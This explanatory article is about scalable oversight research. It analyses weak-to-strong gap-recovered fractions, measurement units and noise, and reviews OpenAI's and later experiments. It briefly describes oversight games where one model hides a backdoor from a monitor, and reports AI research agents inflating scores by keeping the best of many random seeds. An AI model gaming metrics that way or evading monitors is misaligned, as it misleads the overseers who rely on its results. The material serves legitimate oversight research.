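# How gap-closed fractions change as models grow and supervisors fall further behind

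## What a recovered fraction measures and why a steady one can hide a growing shortfall

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Developers steer language models largely through human judgement. People write example answers or pick the better of two responses, and training moves the model towards their choices. This depends on people being able to tell good output from bad. Models keep improving while human supervisors stay roughly as capable as they are now, so the difference in capability should grow, and a method that works when the difference is small may fail when it is large.

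Direct testing is difficult because once a task is beyond the supervisors, nobody has a reliable answer key for scoring the result. Researchers therefore study the problem at a smaller scale, with a weak model supervising a strong one on tasks that do have an answer key. The weak model stands in for the human supervisors, and the strong model stands in for a future system far more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states this analogy explicitly.

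These experiments usually report a fraction. Suppose a small model answers 60% of test questions correctly, and a large model, after training on correct answers, gets 90%. A second copy of the large model, trained only on the small model's partly wrong answers, gets 80%. Weak supervision has then covered 20 of the 30 points between the small model and the best the large one managed, and the recovered fraction is two thirds. In general:

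f = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the floor, C the ceiling and S the score that the method achieved. The fraction f is 0 when the method only matches the floor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling, but it can fall outside that range. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on corrupted photographs, and in 11 of 19 kinds of corruption the students did worse than their own weak supervisors, which makes f negative. A value above 1 would mean that weak labels trained the model better than correct ones did.

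Experiments have given conflicting results on whether f rises, holds or falls as models grow. Any such trend takes some care to interpret because the gap in the denominator also changes.

### What counts as floor and ceiling

The formula is the same everywhere. The things people put into it are not.

For weak-to-strong training, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named the fraction the performance gap recovered (PGR) in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The floor is the weak supervisor's own test score. The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, which estimates what that model can do on the task when supervision doesn't limit it. The denominator is therefore the capability gap between supervisor and student on that task. However, Burns and colleagues acknowledge that there will be no correct labels for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. Every PGR comes from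 a task where correct labels exist, so applying it to superhuman models is an extrapolation.

Judging experiments use the same name for a fraction with different endpoints. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposing answers to a question about a story, in front of a judge who could not read the story. The floor is the score of a "naive" judge who sees only the question and the two answers, and the ceiling is the score of an expert judge who has the full text. Stronger debaters change neither score, so the denominator does not reflect the capability gap between debaters and judge, which must be measured separately. A stronger judge can change the floor, the ceiling and the achieved score together.

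The same experiment shows how much the fraction can depend on the ceiling. Human judges scored 60% without help and 88% after reading debates. Khan and colleagues ran no human judges with the full text and took a ceiling of 89% from earlier annotators, which gives a fraction of 0.97. But they expected 89% to be too low, because they had kept only questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly. A ceiling of 100% would lower the fraction to 0.70 for the same judges and debates.

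Interpretability research uses a similar fraction that involves no supervisor. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a model's internal activations from a small number of active features. It can be graded by feeding the rebuilt activations back into the model and measuring how well the model still predicts text. The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) gives the fraction of loss recovered as (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀). The floor H₀ is the prediction loss with the activations set to zero, the ceiling H_orig is the loss of the intact model, and H* is the loss when the model runs on the reconstructions. Because lower loss is better, the numerator and denominator are both negative, so the signs cancel and a perfect score is still 1.

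Here the floor is the weak point. Zeroing the activations can wreck a model so thoroughly that, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) objected, even a poor reconstruction scores high. Take invented losses of 3.0 for the intact model and 3.5 with reconstructions. If deletion pushes the loss to 13.0, the autoencoder recovers 95%. Against a gentler form of damage that pushes it only to 4.0, the same autoencoder recovers 50%. (A compute-equivalent fraction avoids the floor by asking how much training compute would produce an equally good model.)

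A steady fraction can also hide a shrinking shortfall. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner scored safety training by a "closed fraction" whose floor is the model's score before that training and whose ceiling is a perfect score on the benchmark. Because the ceiling is fixed, if a later generation of models starts out safer on the benchmark, the gap is smaller and the same fraction leaves a smaller shortfall.

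So a 0.6 from a debate and a 0.6 from an autoencoder have little in common except the formula used to calculate them. It is worth comparing trends within one family of experiments, but mostly not levels across families.

### The part left over

The absolute shortfall is the distance from the achieved score to the ceiling, C − S. It follows from the definition of f in two steps. The method recovers f(C − W) of the gap, so what remains is (C − W) − f(C − W), and therefore:

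shortfall = (1 − f)(C − W)

A method that always recovers 80% of the gap (f = 0.8) leaves 2 points unrecovered when the gap is 10 points and 6 when it is 30, so the shortfall triples while the fraction stays the same. To keep the shortfall at 2 points across the wider gap, f would have to rise to 1 − 2/30, or about 0.93. A rise to only 0.9 would still let the shortfall grow to 3 points.

If the gap grows by a factor k, the shortfall stays constant only if the unrecovered share, 1 − f, shrinks by the same factor, and it falls only if that share shrinks faster. If the gap doubles with each generation of models, a method that starts at 0.80 would have to reach 0.90, then 0.95, then 0.975 to keep the shortfall constant. On a chart with an axis from 0 to 1, these fractions would appear to level off.

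A fair objection is that the student's gain over its supervisor grows too. In the example, the supervisor scores 60%, and the student scores 68% when the ceiling is 70% and 84% when the ceiling is 90%. Its gain rises from 8 points to 24, and its error rate halves from 32% to 16%. That should please anyone who simply wants a more accurate model.

Imperfect supervision accounts for a larger share of the larger student's errors. Better labels would have removed a net 2 of the smaller student's 32 points of error, but 6 of the larger student's 16, which is more than a third. This share seems the more relevant number for oversight, because the worry is about models that could do the right thing under good supervision but don't do it under the supervision available. It is still based only on a count of errors, so it doesn't show whether they are trivial or dangerous.

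Measuring performance by accuracy also puts an artificial limit on the gap and the shortfall, because no model can score above 100%. If the supervisor scores 60%, the gap can't exceed 40 points, and at f = 0.8 the shortfall can't exceed 8. At that limit the student scores 92%, and all of its errors are part of the shortfall. Further improvement in the underlying model would not change these numbers.

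Log-odds and Elo ratings have no such cap. The log-odds of a score p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and it grows without bound as p approaches 100%. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies Elo, the rating scale from chess, to games between an overseer and a model trying to evade oversight. It uses the standard formula, in which a player rated d points above an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. An Elo difference is therefore the log-odds of winning multiplied by a constant, and a capability gap in Elo can keep widening after the win rate is already close to 100%.

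### The same scores in different units

The choice between a capped and an uncapped unit can turn a rising trend into a falling one.

Suppose a supervisor scores 60%. A student trained on its labels scores 80% against a ceiling of 90%. A larger student with the same supervisor scores 88% against a ceiling of 99%. The table gives the recovered fraction in accuracy, in log-odds, and in the chance of getting ten questions in a row right, assuming errors are independent.

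| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, achieved score, ceiling | 60%, 80%, 90% | 60%, 88%, 99% |
| Recovered fraction, accuracy | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Recovered fraction, ten in a row | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Recovered fraction, log-odds | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Shortfall, accuracy | 10 points | 11 points |
| Shortfall, log-odds | 0.81 | 2.60 |

The same six scores give a fraction that rises, holds or falls depending on the unit, because units differ in how much weight they give to gains near the top of the range. Going from 90% to 99% adds only 9 points of accuracy, but it cuts the error rate from one in ten to one in a hundred, which is 2.4 units of log-odds. Going from 60% to 80% adds only 1.0. The larger student improved its error rate from one in five to about one in eight, while the ceiling's error rate fell tenfold. Those two improvements are similar in size when measured in accuracy,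 but the ceiling's is much larger in log-odds.

The right unit depends on how the model will be used, and the experiment alone can't determine it. If all errors are about equally harmful and nothing builds on the answers, accuracy is the natural choice. If the model works through long chains of steps, or if rare failures are the main concern, the difference between 88% and 99% is enormous, and a unit that makes it look small is misleading.

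Researchers in other fields encountered this problem long before AI researchers did. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from memory research in which experimental conditions have equal, additive effects on memory strength but unequal effects on the outcome variable, the probability of recall, because the curve relating the two bends. In genetics, *The geometry of G × E* shows that passing an outcome through a logistic curve, the inverse of the log-odds, can make two gene variants appear to interact with their environment in opposite directions, depending on where their carriers lie on the curve.

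Some conclusions survive a change of unit. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the relevant rule from measurement theory: some order-preserving rescaling can remove a difference between differences if the lines on the graph don't cross, but none can remove a crossing. The order of W, S and C therefore stays the same under any such rescaling. If a student beats its supervisor in accuracy, it also does so in log-odds, so f stays positive, and if the student falls short of the ceiling, f stays below 1. The exact value of f between those limits can change with the unit.

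Trends in f can also depend on the unit used to measure scores. When the supervisor stays fixed and the ceiling rises, a student whose score stalls or drops has a lower f in every unit, because the denominator has grown and the numerator has not. If the student's score rises but remains below the new ceiling, f still falls in some units, namely those that stretch the top of the range far enough. A reported rise in f under these conditions therefore always depends on the choice of unit.

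The choice of scale also affects comparisons of current systems. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the scores of six AI systems on two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, by fitting a line from MMLU scores to MMLU-Pro scores. A slope of 1 would mean that the distances between systems were the same on both tests. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in raw scores and 1.98 in logarithms of the scores. An analyst using log-odds would conclude that the systems are about as far apart on the harder test as on the easier one, while an analyst using raw scores would conclude that they are nearly a third further apart. Six systems are also too few to estimate the slope precisely, so Costa estimates that the design could reliably detect only departures from 1 of about 25% or more.

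Accuracy also depends on a threshold. A model's probability for the correct answer may rise for a long time before it exceeds the probability of every other answer, and only then is the question scored as right. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) notes that log-probabilities therefore tend to change smoothly with scale, while accuracy can look erratic. A sudden jump in f between two model sizes may come from that threshold alone.

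### Noise when the gap is small

The smaller the gap, the more an error in S changes f. An error of one point changes f by 0.33 if the gap is 3 points, but by 0.03 if the gap is 30 points.

An error of one point is realistic. A score of 80% has a standard error of one point on a test of 1,600 questions and two points on a test of 400, the size of the larger set that Khan and colleagues used for their model judges. A one-point error in the ceiling, C, changes f by f/(C − W), and one in the floor, W, changes it by (1 − f)/(C − W). At f = 0.8 on a 3-point gap, these changes are 0.27 and 0.07. A one-point error in S changes the shortfall, C − S, by one point whatever the size of the gap, because the shortfall is not divided by C − W.

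For trends the consequence is awkward. Pairs of similar models sit at the narrow end of the chart, which is where f is least reliable, and a couple of lucky or unlucky points there can tilt the whole line. Experimenters know this and tend to avoid narrow gaps. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose their two models partly because a substantial gap separated them. The research group EleutherAI tested weak-to-strong training on 25 datasets and set four aside because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999, which left practically nothing to recover. (Its unit was ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so its fractions are not directly comparable with fractions in accuracy.)

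Averaging the fractions across tasks can distort the result further. Suppose a student gains 24 points on a task with a 30-point gap and loses 1.5 points on a task with a 3-point gap. The two fractions are 0.8 and −0.5, so their mean is 0.15. If the points are pooled instead, the student has recovered 22.5 of 33, or 0.68. The mean is about half a unit lower because it gives equal weight to the task with almost no gap, where the loss could easily be chance. Burns and colleagues took the median across tasks for their language benchmarks, which limits the effect of such outliers. Yueh-Han and colleagues deliberately made their closed fraction sensitive to low results. It combines benchmarks by a geometric mean, so a single benchmark with no improvement makes the overall score zero.

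Selection can also inflate f. When researchers try many methods and report the best, its score is partly luck. Yueh-Han and colleagues acknowledge this about their own top scores, each the best of roughly 150 noisy evaluations. If 150 methods were equally good, the best score would average more than two and a half standard errors above the true score. With a standard error of one point, this adds over 0.8 to f on a 3-point gap and less than 0.1 on a 30-point gap. Selection sometimes happens without anyone intending it. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, AI agents searching for better training methods began running many random seeds, keeping the best-scoring model and using it to train the next one.

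### Which side of the gap moved

A capability gap can widen because the student got stronger or because the supervisor got weaker. The formula is the same in both cases, even though they are different learning problems.

A supervisor at 70% and a student with a ceiling of 80% leave a gap of 10 points. The gap grows to 20 points if a better student raises the ceiling to 90%, or if the original student gets a weaker supervisor that scores 60%. At f = 0.8 the shortfall is 4 points in both cases, but the stronger student ends up at 86% and the student with the weaker supervisor at 76%. The stronger student learns from the same labels as before, 30% of them wrong, and has more knowledge of its own to apply to the task. The student with the weaker supervisor has no new knowledge and learns from labels that are wrong 40% of the time. The two gaps are equal in percentage points but not in log-odds,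 where strengthening the student produces a gap of 1.35 and weakening the supervisor produces one of 0.98.

Elo ratings make the asymmetry explicit. Engels and colleagues fit separate lines for how skill at overseeing and skill at evading oversight grow with a model's general ability. Suppose the overseer's rating in a game rises by m_G points for each point of general ability, and the evader's by m_H. Making the evader 100 points more able then lowers the overseer's rating relative to the evader's by 100 × m_H points, while making the overseer 100 points less able lowers it by 100 × m_G. These effects are equal only if the slopes are equal. In a game where one model hides a backdoor in code and another looks for it, the evader's slope was steep and the overseer's nearly flat, so raising the evader's general ability hurt oversight far more than lowering the overseer's by the same amount.

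Researchers often vary the supervisor anyway, because small models take little compute and pairing the best available student with ever weaker supervisors is the easiest way to reach very wide gaps. But the case that motivates the research is a human supervisor whose ability stays fixed while the models improve. On the language tasks that Burns and colleagues studied, the recovered fraction rose with larger students and fell with smaller supervisors, so a plot of f against the size of the gap alone would have mixed two opposite trends.

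## OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments on language tasks, chess and reward models

Research on weak-to-strong training largely starts with experiments that OpenAI published in December 2023. Burns and colleagues paired supervisors and students of many sizes, with GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, as the largest student. Later work has surpassed their scores. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a PGR of 0.97 for a method that AI agents had found, though on a pair of small open models. The 2023 trends are still worth studying because the experiments covered a very wide range of model sizes and the results differed across three kinds of task.

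### Models and tasks

All the models were base models, trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Terms such as "GPT-2-level" are comparisons, since the series did not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

A strong model trained on faulty labels might simply learn to reproduce the faults. Burns and colleagues hoped for better because a large pretrained model should already represent many tasks well. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels would then only need to indicate which task to perform, not teach the model how to do it, and labels with many errors might still be enough for that.

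The 22 language datasets covered subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers turned each one into balanced yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores 50%. They trained the supervisor on the correct answers to half the training questions and had it label the other half with probabilities, such as a 70% chance of "yes". They trained one copy of the strong model, the student, on those probabilities. They trained a separate copy on the correct answers and used its accuracy as the ceiling.

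Each chess puzzle had a single best move, which the model had to write out. The supervisor trained on 50,000 solved puzzles, then labeled another 50,000 with its predicted moves. The test set contained a further 5,000 puzzles.

The third task came from ChatGPT's training. Human labellers had compared replies and marked the better ones, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of turning a base model into an assistant, developers then use the reward model's scores to train the assistant. Burns and colleagues left out that step and measured only how often the reward model agreed with the labellers. This task is the closest of the three to what developers do when they align a model.

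### Three trends under plain training

Plain training fits the student to the weak labels without correcting for their errors. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, so PGR was almost always positive, but how it changed with model size differed across the tasks.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | Above 40% at small gaps, near zero with the smallest supervisors | About 10%, almost never above 20% |
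| With a larger student | Rises | Falls | Stays low |
| With a larger supervisor | Rises | Rises | Stays low |

The high PGRs on the language tasks depend on a decent supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was only about 25%. In a February 2024 talk, Burns and colleagues put the accuracy of a GPT-2-level supervisor at about 62% and that of GPT-4 with correct labels at about 90%. A PGR of 25% on that 28-point gap would bring the student to 69%, which is 21 points below its accuracy with correct labels. A PGR of 50% would bring it to 76%, still 14 points below.

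On chess, students with the smallest supervisors had almost the same accuracy whatever their size. The pretraining data included chess games, so the base models could already solve some puzzles, and Burns and colleagues found that some students with much weaker supervisors scored below the base model of the same size. PGR doesn't show this loss because its floor is the supervisor's score rather than the student's starting score.

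In the ICML 2024 version of their paper, Burns and colleagues plotted reward-model accuracies between roughly 60% and 72%. The gap was therefore at most about 12 points, and a PGR of 10% amounts to about one point of accuracy or less. With a gap this narrow, PGR is noisy for any single pair of models, but noise alone would not keep it this low across so many pairs.

The decline in the gap-closed fraction on chess is a more robust finding than its rise on the language tasks. The chess students' accuracy flattened at wide gaps while the ceiling kept rising, so the fraction declines whatever unit is used to measure performance. On the language tasks, the rise could become a fall if performance were measured in a unit other than accuracy.

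### Why "the gap" is not a single variable

PGR on the language tasks rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, so the gap between them does not predict PGR on its own. Suppose a student has 100 times its supervisor's compute. An experimenter could raise that ratio to 10,000 either by giving the student 100 times more compute, which should raise PGR, or by giving the supervisor 100 times less, which should lower it.

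On chess, PGR fell when the student grew and also when the supervisor shrank, so "wider gaps are worse" is a fair summary there.

The effect of a larger student matters most for human oversight, and here the language results are encouraging but the chess results are not. The supervisor's level still matters even when it is fixed, because on the language tasks a better supervisor gave the same student a higher PGR. It is unclear where people would fall on the scale of supervisor ability when they judge work they only partly understand.

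### The confidence loss

Plain training minimises the cross-entropy between the student's predictions and the weak labels. Cross-entropy measures how badly one set of probabilities matches another, and for any one question it is lowest when the student gives exactly the supervisor's probability. Nothing in it rewards a student for being right where the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term, which rewards the student for confidence in its own answer:

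L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is cross-entropy, f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" on question x, f_w(x) is the supervisor's, and f̂(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α sets how much the student's answer counts. The formula is equivalent to training on one blended label, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x).

If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, the student's prediction rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student still favours "yes" after training. Plain training would use the supervisor's 0.3 as the label, which would pull the student towards "no".

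The student could simply become more confident in whatever it predicted at the start. To avoid this, α begins at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns the task from the weak labels. The cut-off for rounding also moves so that half of each batch counts as "yes". With a fixed cut-off, a student could do well on the second term by answering "yes" to everything. This balancing requires knowing how common each answer is, and Burns and colleagues consider it practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

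With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the new loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For a gap of 28 points, that would cut the shortfall from 21 points to about 6. Small students did slightly worse with the new loss than with plain training, so PGR rose much more steeply with student size. Some of that steepening may come from the settings, since α rose to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. EleutherAI saw at most a small benefit on a student with 8 billion parameters, which is consistent with the weak effect on OpenAI's smaller students.

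Luck in choosing the method can't explain a jump of this size. The researchers tried many alternatives, and stronger weight decay, dropout and weight averaging all failed to help, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of the development work. A more serious limit is that the method doesn't help on every task. According to Burns and colleagues, results got worse on two or three of the 22 datasets, mostly ones where accuracy did not rise reliably with model size even under correct labels. The method also did not improve reward models.

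On the language tasks, a student that closed about 80% of the accuracy gap (a PGR of 80%) still performed like an earlier generation of model. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Burns and colleagues placed it somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Bootstrapping splits one wide gap between supervisor and student into several narrower ones. A small model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which labels data for a larger one still, until the final student is trained. On chess, Burns and colleagues placed two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student and used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. Students' accuracy then kept rising with their size, whereas without bootstrapping it had flattened at wide gaps. The largest students gained the most. In preliminary tests, the method helped only a little on the language tasks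 and not at all on reward modelling. Engels, Baek and colleagues later analysed similar chains in oversight games.

Small steps helped on chess but not on language tasks or reward modeling. Burns and colleagues conjecture that this is because PGR fell as the gap widened on chess, but held steady or rose on the other two tasks.

This explanation seems incomplete, because several small steps recover more of the full distance than one large step even when PGR is the same at every gap. For example, the original supervisor could be at 0 and the ceilings of three successive students at 1, 2 and 3. If each student recovers 40% of the distance from its immediate supervisor to its own ceiling, the smallest reaches 0.4, the middle one reaches 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.6, or 1.04, and the largest reaches 1.04 + 0.4 × 1.96, or about 1.82. That is 61% of the full distance, compared with 40% for a single step at the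 same rate. At a rate of 10%, roughly that of the reward models, three steps would cover 19%.

Where bootstrapping didn't help, the later steps probably recovered less than the first. One plausible reason is that an intermediate model passes on some of the original supervisor's errors, which would make it a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests. The preliminary tests on reward models may also have missed a real effect, since the predicted gain there is only about one point of accuracy.

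### How much students copy their supervisors

A student with unlimited data and enough capacity would fit its labels perfectly, so it would give the supervisor's answer to every question and PGR would be zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments on language models in which more labels from the weaker model eventually eliminated the student's advantage. The students in OpenAI's experiments had limited data, so how much they copied their supervisors was an open question.

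On yes-or-no tasks, copying determines the student's score completely. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, a the share of its correct answers that the student repeats, and b the share of its wrong answers that the student repeats. Every wrong answer that the student does not repeat is a correction, and every correct answer that it does not repeat is a new error. Therefore:

student's gain = (1 − w)(1 − b) − w(1 − a)

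In a hypothetical example, the supervisor is 62% accurate, and the student agrees with 90% of its correct answers (a = 0.9) and 60% of its wrong ones (b = 0.6). Of all answers, the student corrects 15.2% and gets 6.2% wrong that the supervisor had right, so it is 9 points more accurate than the supervisor. If the ceiling is 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 32%.

Burns and colleagues found that students consistently agreed with their supervisors at high rates, often well above the supervisor's own accuracy, so the students must have repeated some of the supervisors' errors. But larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, even though all were trained to match the same labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. In the talk, Burns and colleagues said that they had not expected this and did not fully understand it. The confidence loss further reduced students'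 agreement with supervisors, mostly on questions where the supervisor was wrong. In a few of the cases where the loss worked best, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on.

The rise in PGR on the language tasks is consistent with larger students copying fewer errors, but that can't be the whole cause, because agreement also fell with student size on chess and reward modelling, where PGR did not rise. On chess, a student that rejects a wrong move still has to find the right one among many. On reward modelling, the students gained about a point at most, so by the formula above they must have corrected only slightly more errors than they introduced.

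On reward modelling with wide gaps between supervisor and student, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the end of its first pass through the training data. The student had seen each example at most once, so it was learning the supervisor's pattern of errors rather than memorising repeated examples, as in ordinary overfitting. Using correct labels to stop training at the best moment would have raised PGR on reward models by about 5 percentage points.

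On the language tasks, stopping training at the best possible point would have raised PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with the more realistic method of stopping when the student best matches the weak labels. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the advantage over the realistic method was about 15 points under plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found similar overfitting in mathematics, and recovered up to 100% of the gap on some models by improving both the labels and the questions.

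Larger students copy fewer errors, yet overfitting is worst at wide gaps, because copying lowers a strong student's accuracy more. A student only slightly better than its supervisor would have made many of the same mistakes anyway, but GPT-4 would have avoided most of them, so even a modest amount of copying makes it get many questions wrong that it would have got right. Many wide gaps also involve a weak supervisor, whose labels contain more errors to copy.

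The student may retain some knowledge that its answers don't show. Burns and colleagues fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read an answer from a model's internal activations. With correct labels, probes on the base models averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for retraining the whole model. After the model had first been trained on weak labels, a probe fitted with correct labels reached 78%, noticeably better than the student's own answers. Weak training had made the right answer easier to read from the activations, even though the student's output did not fully reflect it. Because the probe needs correct labels, it can help diagnose the problem but can't fix it.

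### What OpenAI's researchers concluded

On a hopeful reading, weak supervision can bring out abilities well beyond the supervisor's own, and simple changes to training can greatly improve the results. Burns and colleagues planned to align the first model able to do alignment research, then have it work on aligning its successors. They did not expect to supervise arbitrarily capable systems with this method. They suggested that the plan might require bridging a gap of at most four orders of magnitude in effective compute, but listed this as an assumption that still needed testing.

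In December 2023, Burns and colleagues wrote that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without further work. The conference version of their paper replaces "will likely" with "may". The reward-model result is the most important evidence for this concern, because it comes from the data used to train an actual assistant, and neither the confidence loss nor bootstrapping improved it.

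Burns and colleagues had no settled explanation for the poor result. One idea in their conference version is that base models have no ready-made representation of which reply people would prefer. To test this, they first trained students to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad replies, with the human ratings removed. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model given the same extra training. With perfect stopping as well, it reached about 30 to 40%, in the range of the other two tasks. This gives the idea some support, but perfect stopping requires correct labels, and they point out that some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models and so leaked good behaviour to the student.

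### Two differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their setup is probably easier than supervising superhuman models, one of which they call imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, since they learn from huge amounts of human text. The students in these experiments had no comparable practice with the mistakes of smaller models, so they probably copied their supervisors' errors less than future models would copy human errors, which inflates PGR.

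Human supervision may reduce the upward trend on the language tasks more than it reduces the average gap-closed fraction. In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. But if larger models are better at predicting human judgement, they could copy more of a human supervisor's errors, and the trend could flatten or reverse.

An extreme test shows how much PGR depends on how easily the student can copy its supervisor. The researchers added a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's answer and asked the student for its own view, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 under plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, though a few tasks still showed real gains with the loss. No human supervisor will be that easy to copy, so these results are a worst case.

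Milder tests held the supervisor's accuracy constant and changed only the pattern of its errors. When the wrong labels fell on random questions, students could not predict the errors and were much more accurate than their labels. When they fell on the longest questions, a pattern that is easy to learn, students overfitted to the labels much faster than to those of a real weak model. Two supervisors with equal accuracy can therefore produce very different PGRs. Human errors are unlikely to be random, since people tend to make the same mistakes.

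The other difference is pretraining leakage. The student's pretraining data probably included human-level answers to questions like those in many of the benchmarks, so weak labels only need to elicit something the model was already trained on. No such text exists for superhuman abilities, which Burns and colleagues expect to be harder to elicit. Leakage would therefore also make the measured PGR too high.

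Leakage could also tilt the trend upwards if larger models retain more of what they read. The prompting results hint at this. With only a few solved examples in the prompt and no training on the task, models of most sizes did poorly, but on many tasks the largest did about as well as they did with full training. These models, which also had the highest PGRs as students, could already use the relevant knowledge with little help. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints of open models and found that students surpass their supervisors only after enough pretraining. But this could reflect good general representations as easily as leaked answers.

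One small experiment removes leakage altogether. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise linear probes on the activations of two vision models. These models had learned from unlabeled images through a method called DINO.

| | DINO ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student's accuracy | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
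| PGR, accuracy | 57.8% | 41.5% |
| PGR, log-odds | 57% | 38% |
| Shortfall | 3.0 points | 10.7 points |

Both students beat AlexNet, so weak supervision can bring out abilities for which the model never saw a labelled example. With the more capable student, however, PGR fell by about 16 percentage points and the shortfall more than tripled. The fall is about as large when PGR is calculated from log-odds instead of accuracy. It is probably not due to chance. On the 10,000 test images, one standard error in a student's score is about half a percentage point, which shifts PGR by 7 percentage points for the ResNet and by under 3 for the ViT. But the comparison has only two students, and they differ in architecture and length of probe training as well as in ability. Still, the trend without leakage ran in the same direction as in chess, with the stronger student recovering a smaller share of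 a wider gap.

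## Later tests on open models, from easy-to-hard training to shared errors

OpenAI's models were private, so researchers elsewhere could not rerun its experiments exactly. From 2024, they tried the same idea on models that anyone can download. Students again usually beat their supervisors. The trends with model size are harder to confirm, because few of these experiments kept the supervisor fixed while enlarging the student, the comparison closest to human oversight.

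### One pair of models on 21 datasets

In 2024 EleutherAI used Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Meta's Llama 3 8B. PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, though it varied widely between datasets. This shows that the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models and can occur when supervisor and student come from different developers, but a single pair of models can't show a trend.

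The team then tried several ways to raise PGR, but none consistently beat plain training. They had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the result, and did this twice. They also tried training only on examples the student was unsure about. Finally, they fitted simple classifiers to the student's internal activations and used them either to replace the weak labels or to throw out the most suspicious tenth of them.

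Only OpenAI's confidence loss showed possible signs of helping, with better results on 16 of the 21 datasets. A split at least that good would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. But two tests that also consider the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which suggests that the few drops in performance were large compared with the typical gain.

### Weaker supervisors for the same student

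Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, returned to OpenAI's vision experiment, again with AlexNet as the supervisor. They trained its final layer for different lengths of time to get supervisors of varying accuracy for one student with a ceiling of 74%. PGR was high when the supervisor was close to that ceiling and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. The high values are also the least reliable, because they come from the narrowest gaps. Weaker supervisors also lowered PGR in OpenAI's language and chess experiments. Since Liu and Alahi used the same student throughout, their experiment doesn't show how PGR changes as students grow.

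Results for language models are less consistent. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained Qwen-14B as the student under each of two supervisors, GPT-2 and the more capable Qwen-1.8B. The table compares plain training with their method on questions about science (SciQ) and short passages (BoolQ and CosmosQA).

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 as supervisor** | | | |
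| Gap | 28.7 points | 25.0 points | 22.6 points |
| PGR, plain training | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| Shortfall, plain training | 15.5 points | 24.0 points | 17.7 points |
| PGR, selective method | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| **Qwen-1.8B as supervisor** | | | |
| Gap | 9.6 points | 11.0 points | 10.6 points |
| PGR, plain training | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Shortfall, plain training | 5.3 points | 9.1 points | 8.4 points |
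| PGR, selective method | 71% | 41% | 45% |

Under plain training, PGR is practically the same at both gaps on SciQ and CosmosQA, but the shortfall with GPT-2, the weaker supervisor, is nearly three times as large on SciQ and about twice as large on CosmosQA. PGR alone therefore doesn't show the harm from weaker supervision on these two datasets. On BoolQ, the shortfall grows and PGR also falls.

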